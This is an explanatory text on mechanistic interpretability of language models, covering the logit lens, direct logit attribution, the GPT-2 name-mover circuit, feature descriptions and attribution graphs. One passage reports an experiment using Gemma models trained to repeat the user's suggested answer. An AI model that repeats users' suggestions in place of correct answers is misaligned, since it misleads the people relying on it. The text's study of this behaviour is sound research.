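Readings from the middle layers often contain English words even when the prompt and the answer are in other languages. According to *The Latin Substrate* (Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues, 2026), Wendler and colleagues concluded in 2024 that models process such text through English representations. In 2025, Zhong and colleagues found that Japanese models alternated between English and Japanese, depending on the target language.

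The mix of languages in a model's training data seems to affect which languages appear in its intermediate layers. Trinley, Nakai and colleagues (2025), in *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?*, applied the logit lens to three models translating single words. In translation from English to Chinese, English dominated most layers of Llama 3.1 8B, and Chinese appeared only in the last few. In Chinese-LLaMA-2 7B, which was trained further on Chinese, Chinese dominated most layers. In Aya-23 8B, which was trained on a balanced mix of languages, several languages, including Japanese, appeared in layers 20 to 27, although English was still the strongest.

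English is the source language in this example, so some of the English readings may just reflect the word in the prompt. Trinley and colleagues' formula also omits the final normalisation. That could distort comparisons between layers, because longer vectors give more extreme probabilities and the stream's vectors usually get longer with depth. In Gemma 2 27B, Hollowell measured an average length of about 940 after the first layer and 42,900 after the last.

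Gurgurov and colleagues propose that the shared form is the Latin alphabet, not the English language. They asked models to rewrite Malayalam words in other scripts. When Llama 2 13B rewrote the word for "tiger" in Devanagari, the script used for Hindi, the logit lens showed "ka", "adu" and "va" before the final characters appeared. These are pieces of the Malayalam word *kaduva* in Latin letters. Such pieces also appeared in the last ten layers of Llama 3.1 8B for all five target scripts.

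A third possibility is that the state represents a meaning that isn't tied to any language, and the lens maps it to the closest available token. English words often have their own token, while Llama 3's tokenizer splits Devanagari characters into bytes. The lens would then tend to show English or Latin-script tokens whether or not the model used them as an intermediate step.

Causal experiments only partly narrow the possibilities. When Gurnee and colleagues asked a model in Chinese for the opposite of "small", the Jacobian lens showed the English words "big" and "bigger". Swapping their vectors for those of "long" and "longer" changed the answer from 大 ("big") to 长 ("long"). The model therefore uses those directions to produce Chinese, but they could represent language-neutral concepts of size and length rather than English words.

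Gurgurov and colleagues looked for the components that determine which script the model writes in. In Llama 3.1 8B, they copied the outputs of five attention heads from runs on Hindi in Devanagari into runs on Hindi in Latin letters. This switched the script to Devanagari in 36 per cent of cases when done only for the first generated token, and in every case when done throughout generation. Random sets of five heads had no such effect. They found no comparable small group of heads for switching from Devanagari to Latin letters. This difference fits the idea that Latin script is the default, but it doesn't show that the model has to spell a word in Latin letters before it can write it in another script.

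## Tracing a logit back to attention heads and MLPs

Direct logit attribution splits a final logit into one contribution from each attention head and MLP. This shows which components raised or lowered the logit, while a lens reading shows only which tokens score highest after a given layer.

### Splitting a logit into contributions

The method works because the stream after the last layer is a sum of component outputs. Let $e$ be the embedding at the last position and $c_1, c_2, \dots$ the outputs of all the heads and MLPs there. As before, r is the root mean square of the final stream, and D is the diagonal matrix of learned factors in the final RMSNorm. If $w_t$ is token t's row of W, the token's logit is

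$$z_t = \frac{1}{r}\,w_t^\top D\,e + \sum_k \frac{1}{r}\,w_t^\top D\,c_k .$$

Once the model has run, r is a known number, so the sum is exact. The same split works with LayerNorm, because subtracting the average is also linear. GPT-2 Small has 12 layers of 12 heads, so apart from bias terms, each logit splits into 144 contributions from heads, 12 from MLPs and one from the embedding.

The toy model has no normalisation, so each contribution is just W times the added vector.

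| Component | Vector added | A | B | C | D | C minus A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Attention | (0, 2) | 0 | 2 | 2 | −2 | 2 |
| MLP | (1, −1) | 1 | −1 | 0 | 2 | −1 |
| Total | (2, 1) | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

Researchers usually break down the difference between two logits into each component's contribution, as in the last column. A component that adds 5 to every logit changes no probabilities, but it would seem to support any token whose logit was examined alone. Taking a difference cancels the shared 5. The difference is also the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, so C's lead of 1 makes it 2.7 times as likely as A. Probabilities can't be broken down the same way, because softmax is nonlinear and the contributions would not add up.

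The result depends on the comparison token. The toy MLP adds nothing to C's logit, but it lowers that logit by 1 relative to A's and raises it by 1 relative to B's.

### Reading weights as maps between tokens

Direct logit attribution describes one prompt at a time. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage et al., 2021) shows how to interpret a head's weights without a prompt by combining its four matrices into two products. The OV matrix, $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$, determines what the head writes when it attends to a position, and the QK matrix, $W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$, determines where it attends.

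Let E be the embedding matrix. Multiplying by the embeddings and the output matrix turns both products into V × V tables:

$$W\,W_{OV}\,E^\top \qquad\text{and}\qquad E\,W_{QK}\,E^\top .$$

The entry in row t, column s of the OV table is the amount a head adds to token t's logit when it attends fully to token s, before the final normalisation. The same entry of the QK table is the head's attention score when the current token is t and the earlier one is s, before the division by $\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$.

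Suppose the toy prompt is "B A" and the embeddings equal the rows of W, as in models that share the two matrices. Let the head's QK matrix have rows (0, 10) and (0, 0). From A's position, B scores 10 and A scores 0, so nearly all the attention goes to B. If the OV matrix doubles every vector, the head turns B's embedding (0, 1) into (0, 2), which is the attention output in the table above. The diagonal of this head's OV table is (2, 2, 4, 4). Researchers call this a copying head because every diagonal entry is positive, so attending to any token raises that token's own logit.

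With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, each table has about 2.5 billion entries, but its rank is at most 64, the length of the vectors inside a head. The tables are most reliable for the first layer. Heads in later layers receive a residual stream that already contains the output of earlier layers, so a token's embedding is a poor approximation of their input. Many recent models also rotate queries and keys according to position, so one QK table cannot cover every distance between two tokens.

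An MLP's weights split into neurons. Neuron j has a key vector $k_j$ and a value vector $v_j$, and the block adds

$$\sum_j \sigma(k_j^\top x)\,v_j$$

to the stream. The key determines when the neuron is active, and the value determines what it writes. Geva and colleagues projected value vectors through W in 2022 and described them as promoting concepts, because the top tokens often shared a theme. Dar and colleagues extended the projection to whole weight matrices.

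The toy MLP could have two ReLU neurons with keys (1, 0) and (0, 1) and values (1, 0) and (0, −0.5). After attention the stream is (1, 2), so the activations are 1 and 2, and the block adds (1, 0) + (0, −1) = (1, −1). The first neuron raises C's logit by 1 and the second lowers it by 1, which gives the zero in the table.

Many value vectors don't project to a clear theme. In Oskin's more interpretable transformer, 78 per cent of the MLP inputs were selective detectors that switched sharply on and off, but only about half could be matched to a category of words, even after correcting for the drift between layers. The unmatched ones tended to represent abstract concepts. A list of promoted tokens can therefore miss what a neuron detects, though the proportions may differ in an ordinary transformer.

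### A circuit for choosing between two names

Attribution is often the first step in finding a circuit. In the best-known example, *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied GPT-2 Small on prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object.

They generated prompts from 15 sentence templates and 100 first names, and measured the logit of the correct name minus that of the repeated one. Over 100,000 prompts the difference averaged 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1. The correct name had the higher logit in 99.3 per cent of cases.

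*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of only 79.7 per cent for the same model and task. The prompts may differ, but a stricter scoring rule, such as requiring the correct name to be the top prediction, could also explain the gap. The logit difference between the two names ignores every other token. The correct name's probability averaged 49 per cent in Wang and colleagues' data, so a word such as "the" may sometimes rank above it.

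Wang and colleagues used path patching to find the heads that write the answer. They ran each prompt and a copy with the names replaced by three unrelated ones. Then they reran the original prompt with one head's output taken from the copy and every other head's output held at its original value. Any change in the logit difference therefore came from that head without passing through another one. This differs slightly from direct logit attribution because the MLPs could still respond to the change.

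Only a few heads in the last layers had a large effect, and three of them raised the correct name's logit. Wang and colleagues call these three Name Movers because they attend mainly to that name, with an average attention weight of 0.59, and copy it to the output.

Two projections through W supported this interpretation. Across 500 prompts, a Name Mover's attention to a name had a correlation above 0.81 with how much its output raised that name's logit. The researchers also applied each head's OV matrix to the stream at a name's position after the first MLP, rather than to the raw embedding. For Name Movers, the name was among the top five tokens more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head.

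They then worked backwards, patching the heads that affect the Name Movers and then the heads that affect those. The finished circuit has 26 heads in seven groups.

| Group | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous Token | 2 | Copy information about "John" to the token after it |
| Duplicate Token | 3 | Attend from the second "John" to the first and signal the repetition |
| Induction | 4 | Signal the same repetition by attending to the token after the first "John" |
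| S-Inhibition | 4 | Pass the signal to the end of the prompt and steer the Name Movers away from "John" |
| Name Mover | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative Name Mover | 2 | Attend to names and lower their logits |
| Backup Name Mover | 8 | Replace the Name Movers if someone removes them |

When a text contains A B and later A again, induction heads usually attend to B and raise its logit. In this circuit, however, the S-Inhibition heads use the induction heads' output to locate the first "John".

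### Contributions and effects

A component's direct contribution to a logit can differ from the effect of removing the component, because later components may respond to the change. Suppose we remove the toy model's attention output. The stream before the MLP is then (1, 0) instead of (1, 2), so the second neuron stays off and the MLP adds (1, 0). The final state is (2, 0), and A and C tie with logits of 2. Direct attribution credits attention with 2 points of C's lead over A, but removing attention lowers the lead by only 1, because the MLP had been cancelling half of what attention added.

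Activation patching measures this total effect because the model recomputes everything after the patched component. Knocking out a component works the same way, but replaces its output with zero or an average over many prompts instead of its output from another run.

Wang and colleagues measured erasure in the Negative Name Movers. When they knocked out the three Name Movers, the negative heads lowered the correct name's logit by less, and one began to raise it. Part of the negative heads' contribution was therefore a response to the Name Movers, so adding up the contributions would overstate the importance of both groups. Wang and colleagues suggest that the negative heads make the model's predictions less confident, which would reduce the penalty for confident mistakes during training.

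The same experiment shows that other heads can compensate when some are removed, which researchers call self-repair. The Name Movers had the largest positive contributions to the logit difference, but removing them reduced it by only 5 per cent. Eight other heads compensated for much of the loss. Wang and colleagues think this may come from dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network, but they did not test the idea.

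Patching alone could also mislead here, since a 5 per cent drop makes the Name Movers look almost irrelevant. Path patching prevents the other heads from compensating, and so shows that the Name Movers do most of the copying in the normal run.

The S-Inhibition heads have the opposite problem, because their effect is large but mostly indirect. They change the Name Movers' queries, so their outputs don't need to favour either name. Wang and colleagues replaced these outputs with ones from altered prompts. The average logit difference fell from 3.55 to 2.45 when the altered prompts had random names in the same positions, to −0.99 when they reversed the order of the first two names, and to −3.16 when they exchanged the two people's roles. In the last case, the model preferred "John" almost as strongly as it had preferred "Mary". The heads therefore transmit both the repeated name and its position,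 and position has the larger effect.

Normalisation causes a different error, because attribution holds the scale r fixed. Suppose the toy model had an RMSNorm without learned factors. For the state (2, 1), r is 1.58, and C's logit is 3/1.58 = 1.90, of which the embedding contributes 0.63. Subtracting the embedding's vector from the final state leaves (1, 1). This lowers r to 1, so C's logit rises to 2. Holding r at 1.58 would instead give a logit of 1.26.

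Wang and colleagues left out the final normalisation when they measured how strongly the heads wrote each name. They report that approximate corrections gave similar correlations. This is reassuring about the heads' roles but gives little information about the size of their contributions, since multiplying every value by the same number doesn't change a correlation.

The overall scale of the logits can strongly affect a model's behaviour. Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, multiplied the learned factors in Qwen3.5-0.8B's final normalisation by 0.6, which works like raising the temperature. The model's score on a set of 500 maths problems rose from 6.7 to 22.1 per cent, because flatter probabilities made it less likely to repeat itself until it ran out of tokens. A component that lengthens or shortens the residual stream also changes this scale, and attribution with a fixed r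 misses that change. Patching includes it if the normalisation is recomputed.

### How much the circuit explains

Wang and colleagues tested whether their 26 heads were enough by replacing the outputs of all the other heads with an average. On this test, which they call faithfulness, the circuit's logit difference was within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56, or 87 per cent of the model's performance.

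The 87 per cent figure depends partly on what the researchers left in place. They kept all the MLPs running, and they replaced outputs with averages from sentences with the same template, which preserved the grammar. Replacing outputs with zero gave noisy results. The model could still perform the task after they removed almost any single MLP except the first, but not after they removed all the later ones together, and the circuit doesn't explain what those MLPs do.

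A circuit can also be faithful while leaving out heads that affect the answer. A simpler circuit of 13 heads, without the negative and backup groups, came within about 0.1 of the full model, closer than the 26-head circuit. Leaving out heads that lower the correct answer's logit can offset the effect of leaving out heads that raise it.

Wang and colleagues therefore added a test of completeness. If the circuit contains every head that matters, removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model should have about the same effect. This held for random sets of heads and for whole groups. But when they searched for the sets that produced the largest gap between the two, the results differed by up to 3.09, or 87 per cent of the original logit difference. The simpler circuit did about as badly in this search. Both circuits therefore omit something the model can use, and most of the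 sets found by the search had no obvious interpretation.

Wang and colleagues used the circuit to predict a mistake. The circuit relies on finding the repeated name, so repeating both names should make the model err more often. When they added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the share of prompts on which the model gave the wrong name a higher logit than the right one rose from 0.7 to 23.4 per cent. Adding a sentence about John instead lowered the share to 0.4 per cent, so the extra text alone was not responsible. They acknowledge that someone could have found such prompts without knowing the circuit. They also noticed that the S-Inhibition heads attended to the second "Mary", which their analysis hadn't covered.

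It is unclear how far the circuit generalises. In a preliminary look at GPT-2 Medium, Wang and colleagues again found a small set of heads that directly affected the logits, but some of them didn't attend to either name.

The circuit is now so well known that it makes a poor test for AI systems that search for circuits, because an agent that reports the right heads may be remembering them. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5 describes the Name Movers and S-Inhibition heads by citing published work, which it wrongly credits to Anthropic.

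### Do late layers suppress correct counts?

Negative contributions might explain some errors by otherwise capable models. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) asked LLaMA, Qwen and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters to count letters, using prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is". The correct answer was always 1, 2 or 3, and most of the models scored close to the 33 per cent expected from guessing. Base versions of Qwen and Gemma nearly always answered 1, while LLaMA spread its answers almost evenly.

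The models encoded the count internally. A linear probe on the state at the word's last token predicted it with more than 80 per cent accuracy in most layers, even for words outside the probe's training set. At the end of the prompt, where the model has to answer, accuracy in Qwen2.5-3B was consistently below 80 per cent.

Datta and colleagues then used the logit lens to find which blocks moved the model away from the correct answer. Before and after each block, they subtracted the probability of the correct answer from that of the model's chosen answer, and attributed any increase in the difference to that block.

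| Block | Suppression in Qwen2.5-3B | Suppression in LLaMA-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Second-to-last MLP | about 4% | negligible |
| Last attention block | about 9% | about 0.2% |
| Last MLP | about 8% | about 7.5% |

They conclude that the models compute the right count and that late layers then suppress it. Larger and instruction-tuned models showed a similar pattern.

The evidence for suppression is weaker than the evidence that the information is present. The lens measurements cover about 100 prompts, all of which the model got wrong. On such prompts the wrong answer must end up ahead of the correct one, so a gap has to open at some layer even if the model never used the count. The gap can widen while the correct answer gains probability, if the wrong answer gains more. In Qwen2.5-3B, the last layer raised the default answer's probability by about 30 per cent. If all these figures are percentage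 points, the last layer widened the gap by only about 17 points, so the correct answer must have gained about 13.

Activation patching provided limited support. Datta and colleagues paired prompts such as "The number of a's in apple is" with altered ones such as "The number of a's in ada is". They copied a component's output from the original run into the altered run and calculated

$$\text{restoration} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}} - \Delta_{\text{altered}}}{\Delta_{\text{original}} - \Delta_{\text{altered}}},$$

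where Δ is the logit of the original prompt's answer minus the average logit of the two likeliest wrong answers. A restoration of 1 means that the patch fully recovers the original preference, and a negative value means that it makes matters worse.

No attention layer consistently restored more than about 5 per cent, so the models don't seem to have dedicated heads for moving the count to the end of the prompt. One head in Qwen2.5-3B had a restoration of about −10 to −15 per cent. The paper gives this as evidence of suppression in the final layer, but it places the head in layer 32 of a 36-layer model.

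The patching experiments also used only prompts on which the model favoured the correct answer, while the lens measurements used only prompts it got wrong. Knocking out the late MLPs on those prompts would be a more direct test. If those MLPs suppress a correct answer, the model should count better without them.

### Finding heads without the vocabulary

Some of this analysis is possible without the embedding or output matrix. Takehi and colleagues at MIT reported in 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could identify a small transformer's copying heads and training language from its middle layers alone. Kundu repeated the experiment with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on newly trained networks.

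Kundu trained three transformers to predict text one character at a time, one on Python code, one on Japanese in Latin letters and one on English. Each had four layers of six heads and a width of 384. Kundu then removed the embeddings, the final normalisation and the output matrix, leaving about 7.1 million weights in each model and no indication of which character was which. Claude could analyse these weights with Python code but could not run any part of the models. It had to identify the type of text each model was trained on, its induction heads and its previous-token heads.

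The OV and QK matrices of the middle layers are still available in this setting, and some of their properties don't depend on the vocabulary. For example, a change of basis replaces $W_{OV}$ with $G^{-1}W_{OV}G$, which has the same eigenvalues. In the toy copying head, both eigenvalues are 2. Positive eigenvalues suggest copying because the head writes in the directions it reads.

Induction heads need an earlier head to write information about the previous token, which they then use as a key. Multiplying the later head's QK matrix by the earlier head's OV matrix shows how strongly the two are connected. Claude calculated these products in all 15 runs and compared them with results for random matrices. The prompt hadn't suggested this method, but it is the standard analysis from Elhage and colleagues' work, which Claude had probably seen in training.

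To score the answers, Kundu ran the complete models on random characters repeated twice and measured how much each head attended to the token after the first copy. Each model had one head above the threshold of 0.3.

| Training text | Correct language | Included the induction head | Most common list of induction heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | Four heads, one correct |
| Japanese in Latin letters | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | One head, correct |
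| English | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | Three heads, one correct |

The average F1 score for induction heads, which penalises both missed heads and false ones, was 0.70. The Japanese result is the most impressive, because Claude picked the one correct head out of 24 every time. For the Python model, it named four of the six heads in the last layer. Guessing that induction heads sit in the last layer and picking four at random would include the right one two-thirds of the time. But in every run, all the heads Claude named had higher measured scores than any it left out, which random picks would rarely achieve.

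The average F1 score for previous-token heads was 0.78. Claude never found the strongest of these heads in the Python model, because it assumed that they occur only in the first layer.

On the language question, Claude answered "English" in all 15 runs, with a stated confidence of 30 to 40 per cent, so its five correct answers don't show that it could identify the language. It had useful evidence, having estimated that the Python model used 75 to 100 distinct characters and the others 26 to 38, but it argued that each estimate fitted English. Astra had named the correct language in all six attempts. The two studies used different networks, and Takehi and colleagues reported no grading rules or controls, so it is unclear whether the difference comes from Claude and Astra or from the experiments.

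Kundu's results come from one small network per language. Kundu's other experiments included untrained networks to see whether Claude would invent an answer, but this one did not. Including an untrained network here would have shown whether Claude names heads in the last layer regardless of the weights.

In another of Kundu's experiments, Claude compared pairs of Gemma 3 270M models. One model in each pair had learned to repeat the user's suggested answer, and the other had learned to answer correctly. This time Claude had the embedding matrix, which Gemma also uses as its output matrix. Claude used it to project each head's OV matrix onto tokens and look for heads that copied answer labels such as "A" or "3". It identified the model that repeated suggestions in all six runs, but these covered only three pairs, and random guessing would get all three right one time in eight.

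Claude was less successful at locating the behaviour. The heads it named from the weights all failed Kundu's test, which required them to attend much more to the suggestion in one model than in the other. When Claude could also see attention patterns on prompts it wrote, it named different heads in earlier layers, and those passed in all six runs. The test measured only attention, so the first set may still copy labels. Kundu did not knock out either set to see whether the behaviour disappeared.

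## Describing features by the tokens they promote

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Zhang and colleagues give the usual explanation, superposition, in which a model represents more properties than it has neurons, so each neuron helps to represent several. Many researchers therefore study features instead of neurons. A feature is a direction in activation space that stands for one property, and a quick way to label it is to multiply that direction by W and see which tokens it promotes.

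### How researchers obtain features

To find features, researchers train a small network called a sparse autoencoder on vectors from inside the model. It breaks a vector x down and rebuilds it in two steps:

$$a = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b), \qquad \hat{x} = \sum_j a_j f_j + b'.$$

Here $a_j$ is the activation of feature j, and $f_j$ is its decoder direction. Training brings $\hat{x}$ close to x and penalises active features, so only a few are active at once. Features usually far outnumber dimensions. For example, one of OpenAI's autoencoders for GPT-2 Small has about 32,000 features, while the model's width is 768.

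A transcoder uses the same two steps but predicts an MLP's output from its input, so its features can stand in for the MLP's neurons.

The logit projection $Wf_j$ of a feature's decoder direction $f_j$ is the feature's token list. Multiplying the scores in this list by the activation $a_j$ gives the feature's direct contribution to the logits, apart from normalisation.

Suppose a transcoder for the toy model has a feature that sums the stream's two coordinates and is active only when the sum exceeds 1.5. If the embeddings equal the rows of W, C's embedding (1, 1) gives an activation of 2, and the other three tokens leave the feature inactive. If the feature's decoder direction is (1, −2), its projection is (1, −2, −1, 3). C therefore activates the feature, but the feature promotes D most.

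### A feature that links business to war

Real features can show the same mismatch. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, describe a feature that is active mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance but promotes the concept of war in the model's output. The two descriptions fit together because the feature helps the model produce phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

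Mismatches like this are expected in a model that predicts the next token. To help produce "war" after "bidding", a feature has to be active before "war" appears. The activating texts therefore show what comes before the predicted tokens in the list.

In a sample of 100 features from Gemma-2 2B, Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared descriptions based on activating texts with descriptions based on token lists:

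| Relation between the two descriptions | Share of features |
|---|---|
| Similar | 41% |
| Different aspects that make sense together | 23% |
| Token list gives a broader concept | 23% |
| No clear relation | 13% |

They considered only descriptions that had passed their tests of accuracy, so the two kinds may disagree more often among features in general.

The texts that activate a feature can also mislead researchers about what it represents. Hollowell found that at least 52 per cent of the 171 emotion vectors in Gemma 2 27B activated most strongly on a token with no conceptual content. When a document contained the emotion's own word, activation peaked on that word only 6.1 per cent of the time. Researchers often use the same kind of evidence to label autoencoder features, though Hollowell's vectors are not themselves autoencoder features.

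### Testing both kinds of description

Gur-Arieh and colleagues used more than 12,000 autoencoder features and neurons to test three ways of describing a feature. In each, a language model turned the evidence into a short description.

- **Activating texts:** the passages on which the feature is most active.
- **Vocabulary projection:** the 50 highest and 50 lowest tokens when W multiplies the decoder direction.
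- **Token change:** the tokens whose logits change most, on average, when the researchers set the feature to a high value on 32 random prompts.

Vocabulary projection measures only a feature's direct path to the output, while token change also includes the response of later layers. For all the MLP features in Gemma-2 2B, vocabulary projection took about 140 times less computation than collecting activating texts, and token change took about 390 times less.

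To test whether a description captured what activates a feature, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate it and five that should not. The description passed if the feature's average activation was higher on the first five. An inactive feature has zero activation on both sets, so its description fails, which probably explains why some pass rates were far below 50 per cent.

For the output test, the researchers held a feature at a set value while the model wrote text. Another language model then received the feature's description and three sets of text, one written with that feature held and two with random features held, and had to pick the set that matched the description. Random guessing would succeed a third of the time.

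The table gives the pass rates for three groups of autoencoder features, with the trigger test first and the output test second. The margins of error are between 1.4 and 2.9 percentage points.

| Evidence | Llama-3.1 8B, MLP | GPT-2 Small, residual stream | GPT-2 Small, MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activating texts | 56.4 / 49.6 | 44.4 / 44.1 | 39.7 / 34.0 |
| Vocabulary projection | 20.2 / 48.2 | 23.7 / 42.8 | 6.3 / 38.3 |
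| Token change | 25.4 / 53.1 | 25.4 / 43.4 | 6.1 / 36.5 |
| All three, as raw evidence | 62.7 / 51.6 | 60.4 / 47.2 | 50.2 / 37.1 |
| All three descriptions, joined | 39.1 / 55.5 | 42.4 / 46.9 | 24.4 / 37.2 |

Activating texts were much better at identifying what triggers a feature. Gur-Arieh and colleagues conclude that the two output-based methods are better at describing a feature's effects, often by a wide margin. But in these three groups, vocabulary projection beat activating texts on the output test only for GPT-2's MLP features, where it led by about four points.

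Vocabulary projection may have done worse because each decoder direction was normalised before being multiplied by W, and normalising worsened some of Hollowell's token lists. Vocabulary projection also did worse on the output test in early layers and improved with depth.

Combining the evidence helped most on the trigger test, where it raised the pass rate by 6 to 16 points over activating texts alone. The researchers suggest that a longer description makes it more likely that at least one generated sentence will activate the feature. If so, part of the gain comes from length rather than better understanding. On the output test, the best combination beat the best single method in each group by about three points or less. For Gemma-2, the researchers report larger gains of 6 to 10 per cent on both tests.

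Token lists can also help find triggers for "dead" features, which never activate on a reference set of texts. Gur-Arieh and colleagues built about 1,600 prompts for each of 1,850 such features, using the listed tokens and the descriptions. They activated 62 per cent of the features in the residual stream but only 9 per cent of those in MLPs. In most successful cases, a single listed token after the start-of-text marker was enough. Some successes could be luck, given so many attempts per feature. Trying random tokens would show how much the lists helped.

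### Features that suppress tokens

The bottom of a token list can be as informative as the top. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) multiplied neurons' output weights by W. Some neurons raised the logits of a related group of tokens, such as years between 1700 and 2050. Others lowered the logits of a group and had little effect on most of the vocabulary.

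The suppressing neurons were active far more often when the next token belonged to the group they suppressed. A neuron that lowers the logits of years is therefore most active when a year is likely. The researchers think these neurons act when a year is plausible but not certain, which would make the prediction less extreme. Someone who saw only the texts that activate such a neuron might conclude that it predicts years.

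In five GPT-2 Medium models with different random starting weights, neurons that promote tokens became more common after the middle layers, but neurons that suppress tokens outnumbered them in the final layers. Five Pythia models showed largely the same pattern.

Even with the sign right, a token list can be misleading about a neuron's overall effect. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) studies a neuron in Pythia 410M that promotes rare tokens and suppresses common ones. The neuron moves the output closer to the general frequency of words, although its token list suggests the opposite, because the model otherwise predicts common tokens more often than their frequency warrants.

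### Attribution graphs

A token list covers only a feature's direct effect on the output. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed attribution graphs to show how features also affect one another. They trained cross-layer transcoders, whose features take input at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. If $y^\ell$ is the true MLP output at layer ℓ, the reconstruction is

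$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'},$$

where $a^{\ell'}$ holds the activations of the features at layer ℓ′.

The researchers then replaced the MLPs of an 18-layer model with this reconstruction. The new model predicted the same next token as the original on 50 per cent of a varied set of prompts. This was a fairly hard test because they used only prompts that the original got right with less than 80 per cent confidence.

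The graph for a single prompt adds back whatever the transcoder missed and keeps the attention weights and normalisation scales at their original values. Its output matches the original model's exactly, but only because the missing parts were added back, so the match is not evidence that the features work the way the model does.

The nodes of the graph are the active features, the prompt's token embeddings, the transcoder's errors and the output logits. With attention and normalisation fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another is linear, and the edge from feature s to feature t is

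$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}.$$

The weight $w_{s \to t}$ measures how far s's decoder directions point along t's encoder direction, summed over all the linear paths between them. The edges into a feature add up to the input to its activation function.

The toy feature has activation 2 and decoder direction (1, −2). If a later feature's encoder direction is (0, −1), the edge between them is 2 × 2 = 4. The edge to D's logit is 2 × 3 = 6. This second calculation is direct logit attribution applied to a feature instead of a head.

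### How a model completes an acronym

One of the published graphs covers the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the 18-layer model completes with "DAG". Three main paths start at the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each path runs from features for the word to features that promote its first letter in the right place, then to features labelled "say DAG", and finally to the "DAG" logit. Other features, which activate inside acronyms, also raise this logit.

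Labels such as "say DAG" describe features by the tokens they promote, so the interpretation of the graph depends partly on whether the token lists are correct.

"National" has little influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word matters mainly through attention. The graph shows what information moves between positions but not why the heads attend to those positions. The word may also matter less because its initial is already in the prompt.

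To test a graph, researchers change a feature's activation and check whether later features and the output change as expected from the graph's edges. In the acronym example, weakening the features for D as the first letter should weaken "say DAG" and lower the DAG logit. Across many prompts, Ameisen and colleagues found that the results generally agreed qualitatively with the graphs, with some deviations. These tests are necessary because the transcoder could produce the right output through a mechanism the original model doesn't use.

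Graphs are also too large to read in full, since even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Removing the less influential nodes typically leaves a tenth of all nodes and a graph that explains 20 per cent less of the behaviour.

### Replications on open models

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a public library for making these graphs. According to PyPI's *circuit-tracer* page, users can also set features to any value and see how the output changes.

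Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations have since reviewed replications on small open models. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report that for the prompt "The state containing Dallas has its capital in", Gemma-2 2B activates features for Texas and then features that promote "Austin". The attribution graph also has direct paths from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to combine reasoning through the state with a memorised association.

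Hanna and Mueller found features in Llama-3.2 1B that mark the ends of clauses. The fragment "Because the suspect changed the file" can continue with "he was arrested", or "the file" can be the subject of the next clause. Changing these features changed how the model continued the sentence, which is stronger evidence than the graph alone.

A study of GPT-2 by the company Goodfire shows why a feature's trigger and its token list should be interpreted together. The prompt was "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", where the next number should be above 11. One feature was active only for starting years that ended in a number close to 11, and it promoted larger numbers and suppressed smaller ones. But another feature promoted even numbers after odd ones, which seems useless for this task.

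The review lists several limitations:

- Error nodes are often so prominent that they hide the important circuits. They have no incoming edges, so the trace stops when it reaches one.
- Each graph covers one prompt. It can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but not directly how it adds any two numbers.
- Transcoders can break up geometric structure. Other researchers have evidence that models represent numbers on a helix and add them with trigonometric operations, while the graphs show something more like a lookup table.

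### Neurons that change confidence

Logit projection misses some components almost entirely because they write in directions that W maps close to zero. These components can still affect the output through the final normalisation.

Suppose the toy model has a third coordinate that W multiplies by zero, and an RMSNorm without learned factors. For the state (2, 1, 0), the normalised logits are (1.55, 0.77, 2.32, 0.77), and C has a probability of 53 per cent. A neuron then adds (0, 0, 4). Its projection is zero for every token, but it makes the state longer, so normalisation shrinks the other two coordinates more. The logits become (0.76, 0.38, 1.13, 0.38). C is still the most likely token, but its probability falls to 38 per cent.

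Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron of this kind in GPT-2 Medium in 2024. It had unusually large weights, and its effect on the logits varied less between tokens than that of any other neuron in the model. Fixing its activation at higher values raised the normalisation scale and the output's entropy, a measure of uncertainty, but barely changed the correct token's rank. They called it an entropy neuron, but cautioned that fixing a neuron's activation does not show how the model normally uses it. In some cases, a higher activation even lowered the entropy.

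Stolfo and colleagues examined these neurons under normal conditions. They replaced a neuron's activation with its average and measured the change in the model's loss twice, once with the normalisation scale free to change (the total effect, TE) and once with it fixed (the direct effect, DE). The share that depends on the scale is

$$1 - \frac{\text{DE}}{\text{TE}}.$$

For entropy neurons, this was about 80 per cent in GPT-2 Small, LLaMA-2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30 to 40 per cent in the Pythia and Gemma models tested. For randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 Small, the total and direct effects hardly differed.

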